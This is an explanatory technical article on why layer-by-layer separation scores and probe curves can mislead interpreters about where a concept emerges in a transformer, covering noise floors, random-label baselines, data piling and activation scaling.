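# How separation scores and plots mislead about where a concept emerges in a transformer

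## What a layer-by-layer separation curve measures

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, often want to know at what depth a model forms a given concept, such as a sentence being false or a request being harmful. They commonly run two groups of texts through the model, one expressing the concept and one not, and record the model's internal numbers for each text at every layer. They then score how far apart the two groups' numbers are at each layer and plot the scores against depth. If the curve stays low for ten layers and then climbs, they may report that the concept "emerges" around layer 11.

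Whether that follows depends a good deal on the choice of score, and on what the researcher means by "emerges".

### From texts to a curve

The model first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is usually in the thousands. Each layer $\ell$ reads these vectors and adds an update to each one:

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + u_\ell$$

The update at one token can also draw on earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention. The running vector $x$ is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Because each layer adds to the stream, what an early layer writes stays there until a later update cancels it.

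A sentence yields one activation per token at every layer, so the researcher has to choose which token's activation to use. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the activation at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. Their texts form a contrast set, two groups of inputs that should differ only in the concept. For each city, they wrote one true and one false statement on the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". They drew the false countries at the same rates as the true ones so that statements ending in "China" would not be mostly true. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, controlled their texts more tightly to study deception. The two texts in each pair contain the same unfinished factual statement and differ only in an earlier instruction to be honest or deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio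 read activations only from the shared statement, because the instruction states the label.

Before the first layer, a shared token such as a full stop has the same vector in every sentence, so the distance between the groups at that position is exactly zero. A separation curve read there therefore starts at zero for any concept, and its early rise shows attention bringing in information from earlier words.

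At each layer, there are two clouds of points in $d$-dimensional space, A and B. Their means are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. Their covariance matrices, $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$, describe how widely each cloud spreads in every direction. A separation score is any number computed from the two clouds to measure how far apart they are.

### The scores in common use

The simplest score is the raw distance between the class means, $\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert$. It takes no account of how widely the clouds spread. A close relative measures an angle:

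$$1-\cos(\mu_A,\mu_B)=1-\frac{\mu_A\cdot\mu_B}{\lVert\mu_A\rVert\,\lVert\mu_B\rVert}$$

The cosine distance between two class means depends on where the clouds of activations sit relative to the origin. Means at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of about 0.02. Shifting both clouds nine units to the left moves the means to (1, 1) and (1, −1) and raises the cosine distance to 1, although the Euclidean distance between the means and the overlap between the clouds stay the same.

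To allow for spread, Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, divides the distance by the overall size of the clouds:

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B)}}$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, adds up the variance in all $d$ directions. Henry likens the score to R. A. Fisher's discriminant analysis but warns that it is not Fisher's criterion, and that two layers with equal $S$ can differ in how well the best possible classifier would separate the classes. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) nevertheless uses the name "Fisher score" for the squared distance divided by the sum of the two traces, which equals $S^2/2$.

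Fisher's own ratio concerns the spread along a single line. Choose a direction $w$, project every activation onto it, and measure the distance between the projected means in within-class standard deviations. That is the standardised gap:

$$g(w)=\frac{w^\top(\mu_A-\mu_B)}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_W w}},\qquad \Sigma_W=\tfrac12(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B)$$

Fisher's ratio is $g^2$. Linear discriminant analysis uses the direction that maximises it, $\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_A-\mu_B)$. Many researchers skip the matrix inversion and use the difference-of-means direction, $w=\mu_A-\mu_B$. Whichever direction is used, $g$ divides only by the spread along it, while $S$ divides by the spread in every direction.

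The silhouette score works point by point. In the form that *LASA* (2026) gives for each layer, $a(x)$ is the average distance from a point to the rest of its own class, $b(x)$ is its average distance to the nearest other class, and the score is the average over all points of

$$s(x)=\frac{b(x)-a(x)}{\max(a(x),b(x))}$$

Tight, distant clusters score near 1 and thoroughly mixed ones near 0.

A probe is instead a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the activations to predict the label. Alain and Bengio introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Working with image classifiers, they found that classes became easier to separate linearly with every layer, and they attributed this to training, which forces linear separation at the last layer. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so truth or toxicity won't necessarily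 become easier to separate with every layer.

Probe accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because accuracy needs a cut-off, and a cut-off that suits one method or dataset may not suit another.

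Raw distance, the cosine score, $S$ and the silhouette train no classifier. But the first three use estimated means, and the means of two finite samples almost never coincide, so each of the three has a noise floor, a positive average value even when the labels carry no information. Fisher's ratio and probes fit a direction to the labelled activations, as does the standardised gap when $w$ comes from the same data. For these scores, it matters a great deal whether the researcher computes them in-sample (on the examples used for fitting) or held-out (on examples kept aside).

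### Three layers, three peaks

The scores can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, horizontal and vertical, and the two classes have the same spread and differ only in their vertical mean.

| Layer | Distance between means | Vertical SD | Horizontal SD | $S$ | Standardised gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.998 |
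| 20 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.81 |

At layer 10 the score $S$ is $2/\sqrt{0.5^2+4^2}$, or about 0.50, while the standardised gap along the vertical axis is $2/0.5=4$. The AUROC column gives values for the vertical coordinate when the clouds are normally distributed.

Raw distance peaks at layer 30, $S$ at layer 20 and the standardised gap at layer 10. A linear classifier does best at layer 10 and worse at each later layer, so someone who plotted only raw distance would wrongly report that the concept emerges late in the network. The horizontal spread at layer 10 is unrelated to the concept but lowers $S$. The same problem can occur with real activations because, as Henry notes, a few dimensions with very large variance can dominate the trace. $S$ therefore also depends on the effective dimension, which is how many directions share the variance.

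### Onset and peak

Published claims rely mostly on two points on the curve. The onset layer is the first layer where the score passes its baseline, and the peak layer is the layer where the score is highest.

Definitions of the layer where a concept emerges vary. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a probe at every layer of nine models and defined the "jumping point" as the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. They read such jumps as the model suddenly understanding a task. But a curve that climbs by five per cent a layer, from 0.50 to 0.90 over twelve layers, has no jumping point. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) define the "belief point" as the layer with the largest single-layer rise in the average probe score of positive examples.

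The layer where the curve peaks is often arbitrary. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), held-out AUROC varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three-eighths of the depth upward, for every model and concept in the sweep. When a curve is that flat, a handful of examples can move the peak. The problem is worse when scores reach the maximum possible value. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a peak for a Llama model at block 14 on one question-answering benchmark and at block 28 on a synthetic one. On the synthetic benchmark, AUROC reached 1.000 across several late blocks, and the researchers themselves call the location of the maximum arbitrary.

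### Readable, computed, used

Even a well-measured onset does not establish what happened at that layer. A concept is readable at layer $L$ if a probe can decode it from the activations there, computed at $L$ if the model builds it there, and used at $L$ if the model's later behaviour depends on its representation there.

A separation score can support at most the first of these, and the example above shows that raw distance and $S$ can rise while readability falls. Readability also doesn't show which layer built the concept. Because the stream carries information forward, a concept that a probe decodes at layer 20 may have been computed at layer 12. It may also have been present earlier in a form that a linear probe can't detect. In an extreme case from *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model for text and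 images, distinguished spatial navigation problems from Boolean logic problems with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers, but interventions along one direction had their largest effect at layer 5. The two kinds of problem differ in vocabulary, so a perfect score at the first layer is unsurprising, and a curve that stays at its maximum can't show where a concept emerges.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept by activation patching, which means inserting an activation, or a difference between activations, from one run into another and seeing what changes downstream. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, did this with Llama-3.3-70B on dialogues in which the conversation partner's expertise shows only in how they write. A probe for the partner's four expertise levels was most accurate at layer 8 (0.79, where chance is 0.25) and fell to near chance by layer 40.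 Patching in the expertise difference moved a readout at the last layer by 0.01 when done at layer 8 and by 0.86 when done at layer 36, on a scale where 1 means full transfer.

The method itself produces part of that climb. A patch at the readout layer has to score about 1, and the readout is another probe, at a depth where expertise is hardly decodable. The near-zero effect at layer 8 is harder to attribute to the method. Okamoto and Sarti also found that patches there barely changed the model's most probable next tokens, while late patches changed about one in three of the top five. The study used one model and 28 synthetic conversations, so the exact layers deserve little weight.

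Patching a layer can also change a model's answer when a probe can barely read the concept there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports this for object tokens in the middle layers of image models trained to count objects. In the final layers, the probe read the count well from those tokens, but patching them did not change the answer.

There is less evidence about how models compute what probes read. Palit and colleagues traced which internal features contribute to a toxicity probe's score at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and removed those that did not also contribute to the next-token prediction. The average probe score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next token never changed. This gives evidence about how the model builds what the probe reads, which no separation curve can show. But a single next token is a narrow test of whether the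 model uses toxicity information, which might well affect later text.

### Picking a best layer

People draw these curves for practical reasons, and how much the ambiguity costs them depends on the purpose.

A separation score can be good enough for choosing where to attach a classifier. Monitoring, for example, only requires that the concept be readable at the chosen layer. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) set out to build a lightweight detector for unsafe prompts. For most of their datasets, they fitted a linear discriminant direction at each layer on 500 prompts and computed its AUROC on 100 held-out prompts. They then trained their detector at the layer with the highest AUROC, which they named the GuardLayer. In the settings where they compared it with an exhaustive search, that layer was always within 0.015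 AUROC of the best one. *LLM Router* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting which model will handle a query well. The layer with the highest Fisher separability was the best or tied-best practical choice in 16 of 18 comparisons.

Ermellino and colleagues also claim that their direction is causally involved in the model's decisions, but their evidence doesn't show this because their test doesn't measure the model's output. They subtracted the probe's direction from the activations of unsafe prompts, fed the altered activations back into the same probe, and found that it now classified nearly all of them as "safe". Subtracting enough of a probe's own direction must lower that probe's score. Subtracting a random direction barely lowers it, because in a space of many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the probe's.

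Locating a mechanism takes more than a separation curve, even at the start. Marks and Tegmark chose their layer by patching. They copied single activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and recorded how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". After that, they measured how the classes separate at the places where patching had moved the answer.

Steering means adding a direction to the residual stream to change what the model does, and the best layer for reading a concept can be the wrong layer for steering it. Bajwa and Poesio picked their detection layer by cross-validated AUROC and found that the best layer for steering can come well before it. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) instead steered at every layer in turn and kept the one that produced the best text on 100 development prompts. The paper describes the chosen layers as lying near a transition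 in the geometry of the steering direction, but in its table the two are 21 layers apart for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct (25 against 46).

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) instead turns each layer's steering vector into a classifier and steers only at layers where the classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, exceeds 0.7. It computes that score on the same dataset that supplied the vector.

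## Random labels: how a fitted direction separates noise

Suppose a researcher runs 100 texts through a model and randomly assigns 50 to class A and 50 to class B. The labels carry no information about the texts, so there is no concept for any layer to represent. The researcher then computes the difference-of-means direction at each layer and projects that layer's 100 activations onto it. The projections still separate the two classes, and the AUROC might be 0.84 at one layer and 0.98 at another.

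Researchers commonly project activations onto this line. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), for example, uses the projection to measure how well the activations for positive and negative answers separate. This is a fair test on new examples, but on the examples used to compute the means, part of the separation comes from the fitting. A short calculation shows how much.

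### Where the gap comes from

Suppose the activations at a layer follow the same normal distribution in both classes, with covariance $\Sigma$, and take its mean as the origin. Each class has $n$ examples, and the fitted direction is the difference between the two sample means, $w=\bar x_A-\bar x_B$.

Each example $x_i$ from class A contributes $x_i/n$ to its class mean, so its projection onto $w$ contains the term $\lVert x_i\rVert^2/n$, which is always positive. The rest of the projection consists of products with the other examples, which are negative as often as positive. For an example from class B, the $\lVert x_i\rVert^2/n$ term is negative. Since $\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ averages $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, the projected class means are about $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n$ apart.

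The standardised gap divides this distance by the spread within each class along $w$. The direction $w$ is itself random, with covariance $2\Sigma/n$, so the variance of the projections, $w^\top\Sigma w$, averages $2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n$. Therefore

$$g\approx\frac{2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n}{\sqrt{2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2D}{n}},\qquad D=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

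$D$ is the effective dimension, often called the participation ratio. As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains, it equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and $d$ when every direction has the same variance. A single strong direction can lower it a lot. If one direction has variance 100 and 400 others each have variance 1, $D$ is only 24.

For two normal distributions with equal spread, AUROC is $\Phi(g/\sqrt2)$, where $g$ is the gap between their means in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With $n=50$, an effective dimension of 50 gives a gap of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ and an AUROC of about 0.84. Raising the effective dimension to 200 increases the gap to 2.83 and the AUROC to about 0.98.

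A new text wasn't used to fit $w$, so its projection doesn't depend on its label, and held-out AUROC averages 0.5 in both cases. But with 50 held-out texts per class, the AUROC of a useless direction has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the best of 30 layers can easily reach 0.6.

The formula replaces a ratio of random quantities with a ratio of their averages. This works well when many directions share the variance, but when one direction dominates, the gap varies widely from one random labelling to the next.

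More data shrinks the in-sample gap, but slowly. At an effective dimension of 200, it takes about 3,100 examples per class to bring the in-sample AUROC down to 0.6, and contrast sets are often far smaller.

### A layer sweep with nothing to find

Suppose the effective dimension rises with depth in a model while the labels remain random. With 50 texts per class, the formula gives the following curve for invented layers.

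| Layer | Effective dimension | In-sample gap | In-sample AUROC | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 50 | 1.41 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 22 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 200 | 2.83 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Only the number of directions that share the variance changes between layers, while the labels stay the same. Yet the in-sample AUROC climbs steadily to almost perfect separation, and someone who plotted it might well report that the concept emerges in the second half of the network.

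The floor depends on $D$ and $n$ but not on which labels the researcher tests, so every weak or absent concept tested on the same texts would produce a curve of much the same shape. When in-sample scores show several unrelated concepts emerging at the same depth, the scores may reflect the effective dimension rather than the concepts.

### Does effective dimension rise with depth?

It is hard to tell whether real models behave like the table, because much of the evidence concerns a different set of vectors. A contrast set supplies one activation per text, so the effective dimension that matters is the one across texts, within each class and at the chosen token position. Several well-known results instead describe how the tokens of a single prompt spread out.

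*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measures prompt entropy, which is low when a few directions hold most of the variation among a prompt's tokens. Skean and colleagues' slides describe it as an effective rank, a close relative of the participation ratio. In Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token, prompt entropy falls in the middle layers, and it falls further in larger models. It stays high throughout BERT, which reads text in both directions. The curve is flatter in Mamba, which is not a transformer. The paper also defines "dataset entropy", which is measured across prompts, but the dip it describes in the middle layers is in prompt entropy.

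Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced that valley to the beginning-of-sequence token. In the middle layers of the six models they plotted, this token's activation grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Its row of the token matrix then outweighs all the others, and the entropy drops. When they removed the update that inflates this activation in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

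If this explanation is right, the valley is largely irrelevant to a contrast set. Tokens in these models attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the opening marker has the same activation in every prompt and adds no variance across prompts. Prompt entropy recovers in the last layers as the token norms even out, but this isn't evidence that the noise floor of a separation curve rises there. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* subtracts the mean before computing effective rank, because the mean direction otherwise dominates the result.

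Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) did measure across texts in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, using the last token of 10,000 sequences at a time in five models with 32 layers each. They estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the possibly curved surface on which the tokens' vectors lie. It peaked between about layer 6 and layer 20 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth. A second, usually smaller peak followed near the last layer. When the words in the text were shuffled, the intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer.

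But intrinsic dimension can't stand in for $D$, because the noise formula depends on linear spread. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) computed both the intrinsic dimension, which allows for curvature, and a linear dimension from last-token activations. Averaged over layers, the intrinsic dimension was of the order of ten whatever the model's width. The linear dimension, the number of principal components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance, was in the thousands and grew in proportion to the width. The linear dimension is closer to $D$ but still too high, because it counts many directions with very little variance. In the earlier example with one strong direction and 400 weak ones, reaching 99 per cent takes 396 components, while $D$ is 24.

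The closest evidence for a late rise comes from *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates the entropy of activations at fixed token positions across 262,144 sentences in Llama 3.2-1B and finds more entropy in deeper layers. However, it covers one small model, and entropy is a different measure of spread. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counts the principal components needed to explain a given share of the variance, and finds that the trend in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia is the opposite of the trend in BERT, Gemma and Llama. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) finds the highest dimension in the middle layers across 58 models, but it measures activations inside the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, and not the residual stream.

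A general rise in the effective dimension across texts in late layers is therefore unproven, and the differences between model families make it doubtful. The noise floor may rise, fall or peak in the middle layers, depending on the model and the texts, so a researcher who wants to rule out noise has to measure the floor.

### Measuring the floor

When $D$ is estimated at each layer from a small sample, the estimate is far too low to use in the formula. The covariance matrix of $N$ activations has variance in at most $N-1$ directions, however many the true distribution has, and the estimate comes out at roughly $DN/(D+N)$. With 100 texts, a true effective dimension of 200 would be estimated at about 67. The formula would then predict an in-sample AUROC of 0.88 for random labels, when the actual value is 0.98. *Intention Collapse* (2026) computes participation ratios across examples at each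 layer, and guards against this bias by repeating the calculation on subsamples of 25 to 200 examples and comparing the trends with those of other estimators.

Shuffling the labels avoids the problem because it needs no estimate of $D$. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) describes the general method, which is to fit a direction that separates the classes, project the data onto it, compute a score, and compare that score with the scores from shuffled labels. The direction has to be refitted for every shuffle, as Yang, Hannig and colleagues (2021) do in *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations*. If the researcher keeps the original direction and shuffles only the labels, the average gap is close to zero, which hides the floor.

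Random labels can score well above zero on real data. *diproperm* (2020), which documents a software package for this test, gives an example with a dataset of mushroom attributes, where the score is the distance between the projected class means. Shuffled labels score about 0.4 on average, and a result must exceed 0.678 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The true labels score more than 2, so in this case the difference between the classes is real.

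Shuffling can overestimate the floor when the true difference is large. A random shuffle rarely puts exactly half of each true class into each new group, so part of the true difference survives in the shuffled data. Yang and colleagues simulated this with normally distributed classes. In 100 dimensions, as they moved the classes further apart, the number of standard deviations by which the true score exceeded the shuffled average first rose and then fell. Shuffles that draw equally from both classes remove the effect, although they make ordinary p-values somewhat too small.

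Comparing the fitted direction with random directions is a different control, and it doesn't detect fitted noise. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a companion to Henry's paper on the score $S$, removes a concept direction from the activations and records how much the separation falls. Across 472 pairs of concept and model, the average fall was 66.3 per cent, and removing the concept direction reduced separation about 2,550 times as much as removing the median random direction. A direction fitted to random labels would also have a much larger effect than random directions on the examples used to fit it, because removing the difference of means removes the entire distance between the sample means, whatever the labels. *Geometric Evolution Maps* says that the random baseline reflects dimensionality and not concept structure.

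### A weak concept in 400 dimensions

Random labels are an extreme case. More often, a layer carries some information about the concept, and fitting adds noise to it. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in each of 400 dimensions, the true class means are 2 apart, and there are again 50 examples per class. The best possible classifier projects onto the line through the true means and puts its cut-off halfway between them, which gives an accuracy of $\Phi(2/2)$, or 84 per cent.

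The researcher knows only the sample means. Their difference is the true difference plus a random error, and the error has an average squared length of $2d/n=16$. The squared length of the fitted direction is therefore about

$$\lVert\bar x_A-\bar x_B\rVert^2\approx 2^2+\frac{2\times400}{50}=20$$

On the training examples the gap is $\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$, which gives an accuracy of about 99 per cent. Only a fifth of the squared gap comes from the concept. On new examples only the true difference contributes, and the gap is $4/\sqrt{20}\approx0.89$.

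| Accuracy | Random labels | True gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample | 98% | 99% |
| Held-out | 50% | 67% |
| Best attainable | 50% | 84% |

In-sample accuracy is nearly the same whether or not the concept is present. Held-out accuracy does distinguish the two cases, but it understates how readable the concept is because most of the fitted direction is estimation error.

This causes trouble for held-out curves as well. When the noise is equal in all $d$ dimensions, the held-out gap for a true gap $g$ is

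$$g_{\text{held-out}}\approx\frac{g^2}{\sqrt{g^2+2d/n}}$$

Suppose the true gap is 2 at every layer, and the number of noisy dimensions falls from 400 to 50 with depth. Held-out accuracy rises from 67 to 79 per cent, although the best attainable accuracy stays at 84 per cent. Accuracy rises because the direction becomes easier to estimate, but the curve could be misread as showing that the concept becomes clearer with depth. The effect shrinks with more examples, and with 1,000 per class, accuracy rises only from 82 to 84 per cent.

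A researcher can estimate how much of a direction is error by fitting it twice, on separate halves of the data. With 50 examples per class in each half, the two directions in this example would have an average cosine of about 0.2, compared with zero for random labels. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applies this check to 1,036 concept directions, using 500 stories per pole of each concept in each half. It tests whether closely related directions, such as warmth versus coldness and empathy versus indifference (with a cosine of 0.943 in one model), are distinct. In all three models tested, the separation between each concept and its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated error. Agreement between halves shows that a direction is repeatable, but not that the stories differ only in the intended concept, because both halves would share any other systematic difference.

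### A floor that stays flat

The score $S$, which Henry tracks across layers, reacts differently to random labels because it divides by the spread in all directions. The squared distance between the means averages $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n$ and the squared denominator averages $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, so the trace cancels:

$$S\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 50 examples per class, the floor would be about 0.20 at every layer of the invented sweep above. The cancellation is slightly imperfect when very few directions share the variance, and in a single dimension the average is 0.16. Beyond a handful of directions, though, a rise in effective dimension alone can't raise $S$, as long as every layer uses the same number of examples.

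The floor depends on $n$, so $S$ values from contrast sets of different sizes are not comparable without a correction. The floor is 0.10 with 200 examples per class and 0.32 with 20. A score of 0.3 may therefore reflect a clear difference in a study with 200 examples per class but only noise in a study with 20.

$S$ avoids the dimension problem but is less sensitive. The weak concept in 400 dimensions has a true $S$ of $2/\sqrt{400}=0.10$. Since squared distances add, the measured score would be about $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.20^2}=0.22$. On a plot, that is almost indistinguishable from the floor of 0.20, even though an ideal classifier could label 84 per cent of the texts correctly. Shuffling the labels would still reveal the difference, because in 400 dimensions the floor varies by only about 0.007 between shuffles.

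### Trained probes can fit any labels

A difference-of-means direction follows from the class averages, without any search for the best separation. A trained probe does search, and with enough dimensions it succeeds on any labels. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of dividing $N$ points into two classes a flat boundary can achieve in $d$ dimensions. For points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the number is

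$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

There are $2^N$ possible labellings. When $N$ is at most $d+1$, the formula gives $2^N$, so a linear probe can separate every labelling. The residual stream often has 4,096 dimensions or more, so a contrast set of 100 texts is far below that limit.

A linear probe has $d$ weights and an intercept, so it has $d+1$ adjustable numbers. Requiring the probe to output exactly $+1$ for each text in class A and $-1$ for each text in class B gives one equation per text. If there are at most $d+1$ points and they are in general position, these equations always have a solution.

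That solution also projects every text in class A to one point and every text in class B to another, which statisticians call data piling. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, note that such directions exist whenever $d$ is at least the total number of points minus one, the same threshold as in Cover's count. Within-class spread along such a direction is zero, so Fisher's ratio is infinite for any labels. Researchers often add a small constant to the covariance matrix to make it invertible. This makes the in-sample ratio finite, but its size depends heavily on the constant.

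In a layer sweep, an unrestricted probe and the difference of means produce different artefacts. At a shared full stop, where all the activations start identical, the probe's in-sample accuracy can jump to 100 per cent as soon as attention makes them distinct. Random labels would then appear to emerge in the first layer.

Where the probe falls between these two patterns depends on how strongly the researcher restricts it. Carmichael and Marron studied the support vector machine, a linear classifier with an adjustable penalty for training errors. With a small enough penalty and classes of equal size, its direction is exactly the difference of means, and the $\sqrt{2D/n}$ formula applies. With a large penalty in high dimensions, it behaves much like the data-piling direction. Two researchers who train support vector machines on the same random labels but set different penalties could therefore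 get a gradual curve in one case and a flat line at 100 per cent in the other.

Even after the number of dimensions is reduced, a trained probe can often separate random labels if there are few points. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) keeps only the first 64 principal components for its trained probes, after finding that this hardly changes the AUROC of difference-of-means probes. By Cover's formula, a linear probe in 64 dimensions can still separate about 99.9 per cent of the random labellings of 100 points. The share falls to a half at 130 points and to less than one in a million at 200.

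Small contrast sets therefore make linear separability a very weak criterion. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue that the widely used concept activation vector method is too strict because it requires a flat boundary between examples with a concept and examples without it. They point out that a network may represent stripes perfectly well and still place tigers and zebras in separate clusters that no flat boundary can divide from lions and cows. That objection is fair when there are many examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, the requirement is too weak, because a flat boundary would separate examples labeled by coin toss as well as examples labeled for stripes.

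### When a perfect fit generalises

A probe with a perfect in-sample score can still be useful. *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models* (Kim, Ahn and Jung, 2022) studies what happens when the number of dimensions grows while the number of training examples stays fixed. Training data always pile up once there are more dimensions than examples. Under some conditions, independent test data also pile up, with one pile for each class, and classification of new examples becomes perfect in the limit. The paper connects this to benign overfitting, where models that fit their training data exactly can still predict well.

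The main condition is that the distance between the true class means grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so nearly every dimension has to contribute something to the difference. For the weak concept above, the gap of 2 in 400 dimensions could come from a difference of 0.1 in each one. With the same difference in each of 4,000 dimensions, the true gap would be 6.3, and held-out accuracy with 50 examples per class would rise from 67 to 92 per cent. Accuracy rises because the squared signal grows tenfold, as does the squared error in the fitted direction, while the noise along any one direction stays the same.

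A layer sweep doesn't meet this theorem's conditions, because every layer of a model has the same width. Kim and colleagues find that when the noise has a few directions whose variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, test data no longer pile up on the direction that best piles the training data. They recover good classification by first removing the strong directions that the classes share, which they identify using a separate part of the data. Residual-stream activations probably resemble this harder case, since a few dimensions can dominate their total variance.

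## Correct answers and harmful prompts: distances that change with scale

A score can mislead even when there are enough examples to make noise negligible. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 10,000 successful and 10,000 failed attempts at mathematics problems, for which the noise floor of the score $S$ would be only about 0.014. The paper plotted the raw distance between the two class means at each layer, found that it rises with depth, and concluded that deeper layers hold a clearer signal of correctness. But the distance would also rise if the activations simply grew larger from layer to layer.

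### Right and wrong reasoning

CLUE uses a model's activations to judge whether its answers are correct. It covers models that write out their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before they answer. At every layer, Liang and colleagues subtract the activation at the opening marker from the activation at the closing marker, which should leave mostly what the reasoning changed. They average these differences separately over correct and incorrect attempts. CLUE then labels a new attempt correct if it lies closer to the average for correct attempts than to the average for incorrect ones, with the distances averaged over all layers.

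Liang and colleagues tested this on new problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The table compares CLUE's accuracy with the accuracy of giving every attempt the more common label. The last column averages CLUE's accuracy on correct attempts and on incorrect ones, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Model and test | CLUE | Same label every time | Average over the two classes |
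|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 81% | 55% | 80% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 85% | 65% | 85% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 81% | 79% | 70% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 78% | 75% | 75% |

For Polaris, CLUE is barely more accurate overall than labeling every attempt correct, but the last column shows that it does distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones.

Failed attempts come disproportionately from hard problems, so CLUE might be detecting difficulty. Liang and colleagues also used CLUE to rank 64 attempts at the same problem, a test that rules out difficulty as the only explanation. With Nemotron on AIME 2024, the top-ranked attempt was right for 66.7 per cent of problems, compared with 45.0 per cent for the average attempt. The top-ranked attempt beat the average in eight of nine combinations of model and test, though often by little, and an AIME year has only 30 problems.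 On questions from fields such as physics, law and finance, CLUE's accuracy was about 60 per cent.

The activations probably carry information about correctness, but these results don't show at which layer it forms, because the classifier pools all the layers. Layers with larger activations also count for more in the average. Held-out accuracy for each layer would be far more informative, but the only layer-by-layer number Liang and colleagues report is the distance between the means.

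### Why distances grow with depth

Suppose someone multiplies every activation at a layer by ten. The class means move ten times as far apart, and the spread within each class also grows tenfold. A linear classifier with weights $w$ and intercept $b$ needs only smaller weights to make exactly the same decisions:

$$w^\top x+b=\left(\tfrac{w}{10}\right)^\top(10x)+b$$

The best attainable accuracy, AUROC, $S$, the standardised gap and the cosine score all stay the same, and only the raw distance changes. (A probe trained with a penalty on large weights may change a little, which is one reason to rescale activations before training.)

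Real activations grow with depth in many models. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured the norm (length) of the residual-stream vector in GPT2-XL. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew by about 4.5 per cent a layer, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. If all the activations scaled up uniformly at that rate, two class means 1 unit apart at layer 5 would be 4.9 units apart at layer 41, but the classes would be no easier or harder to separate.

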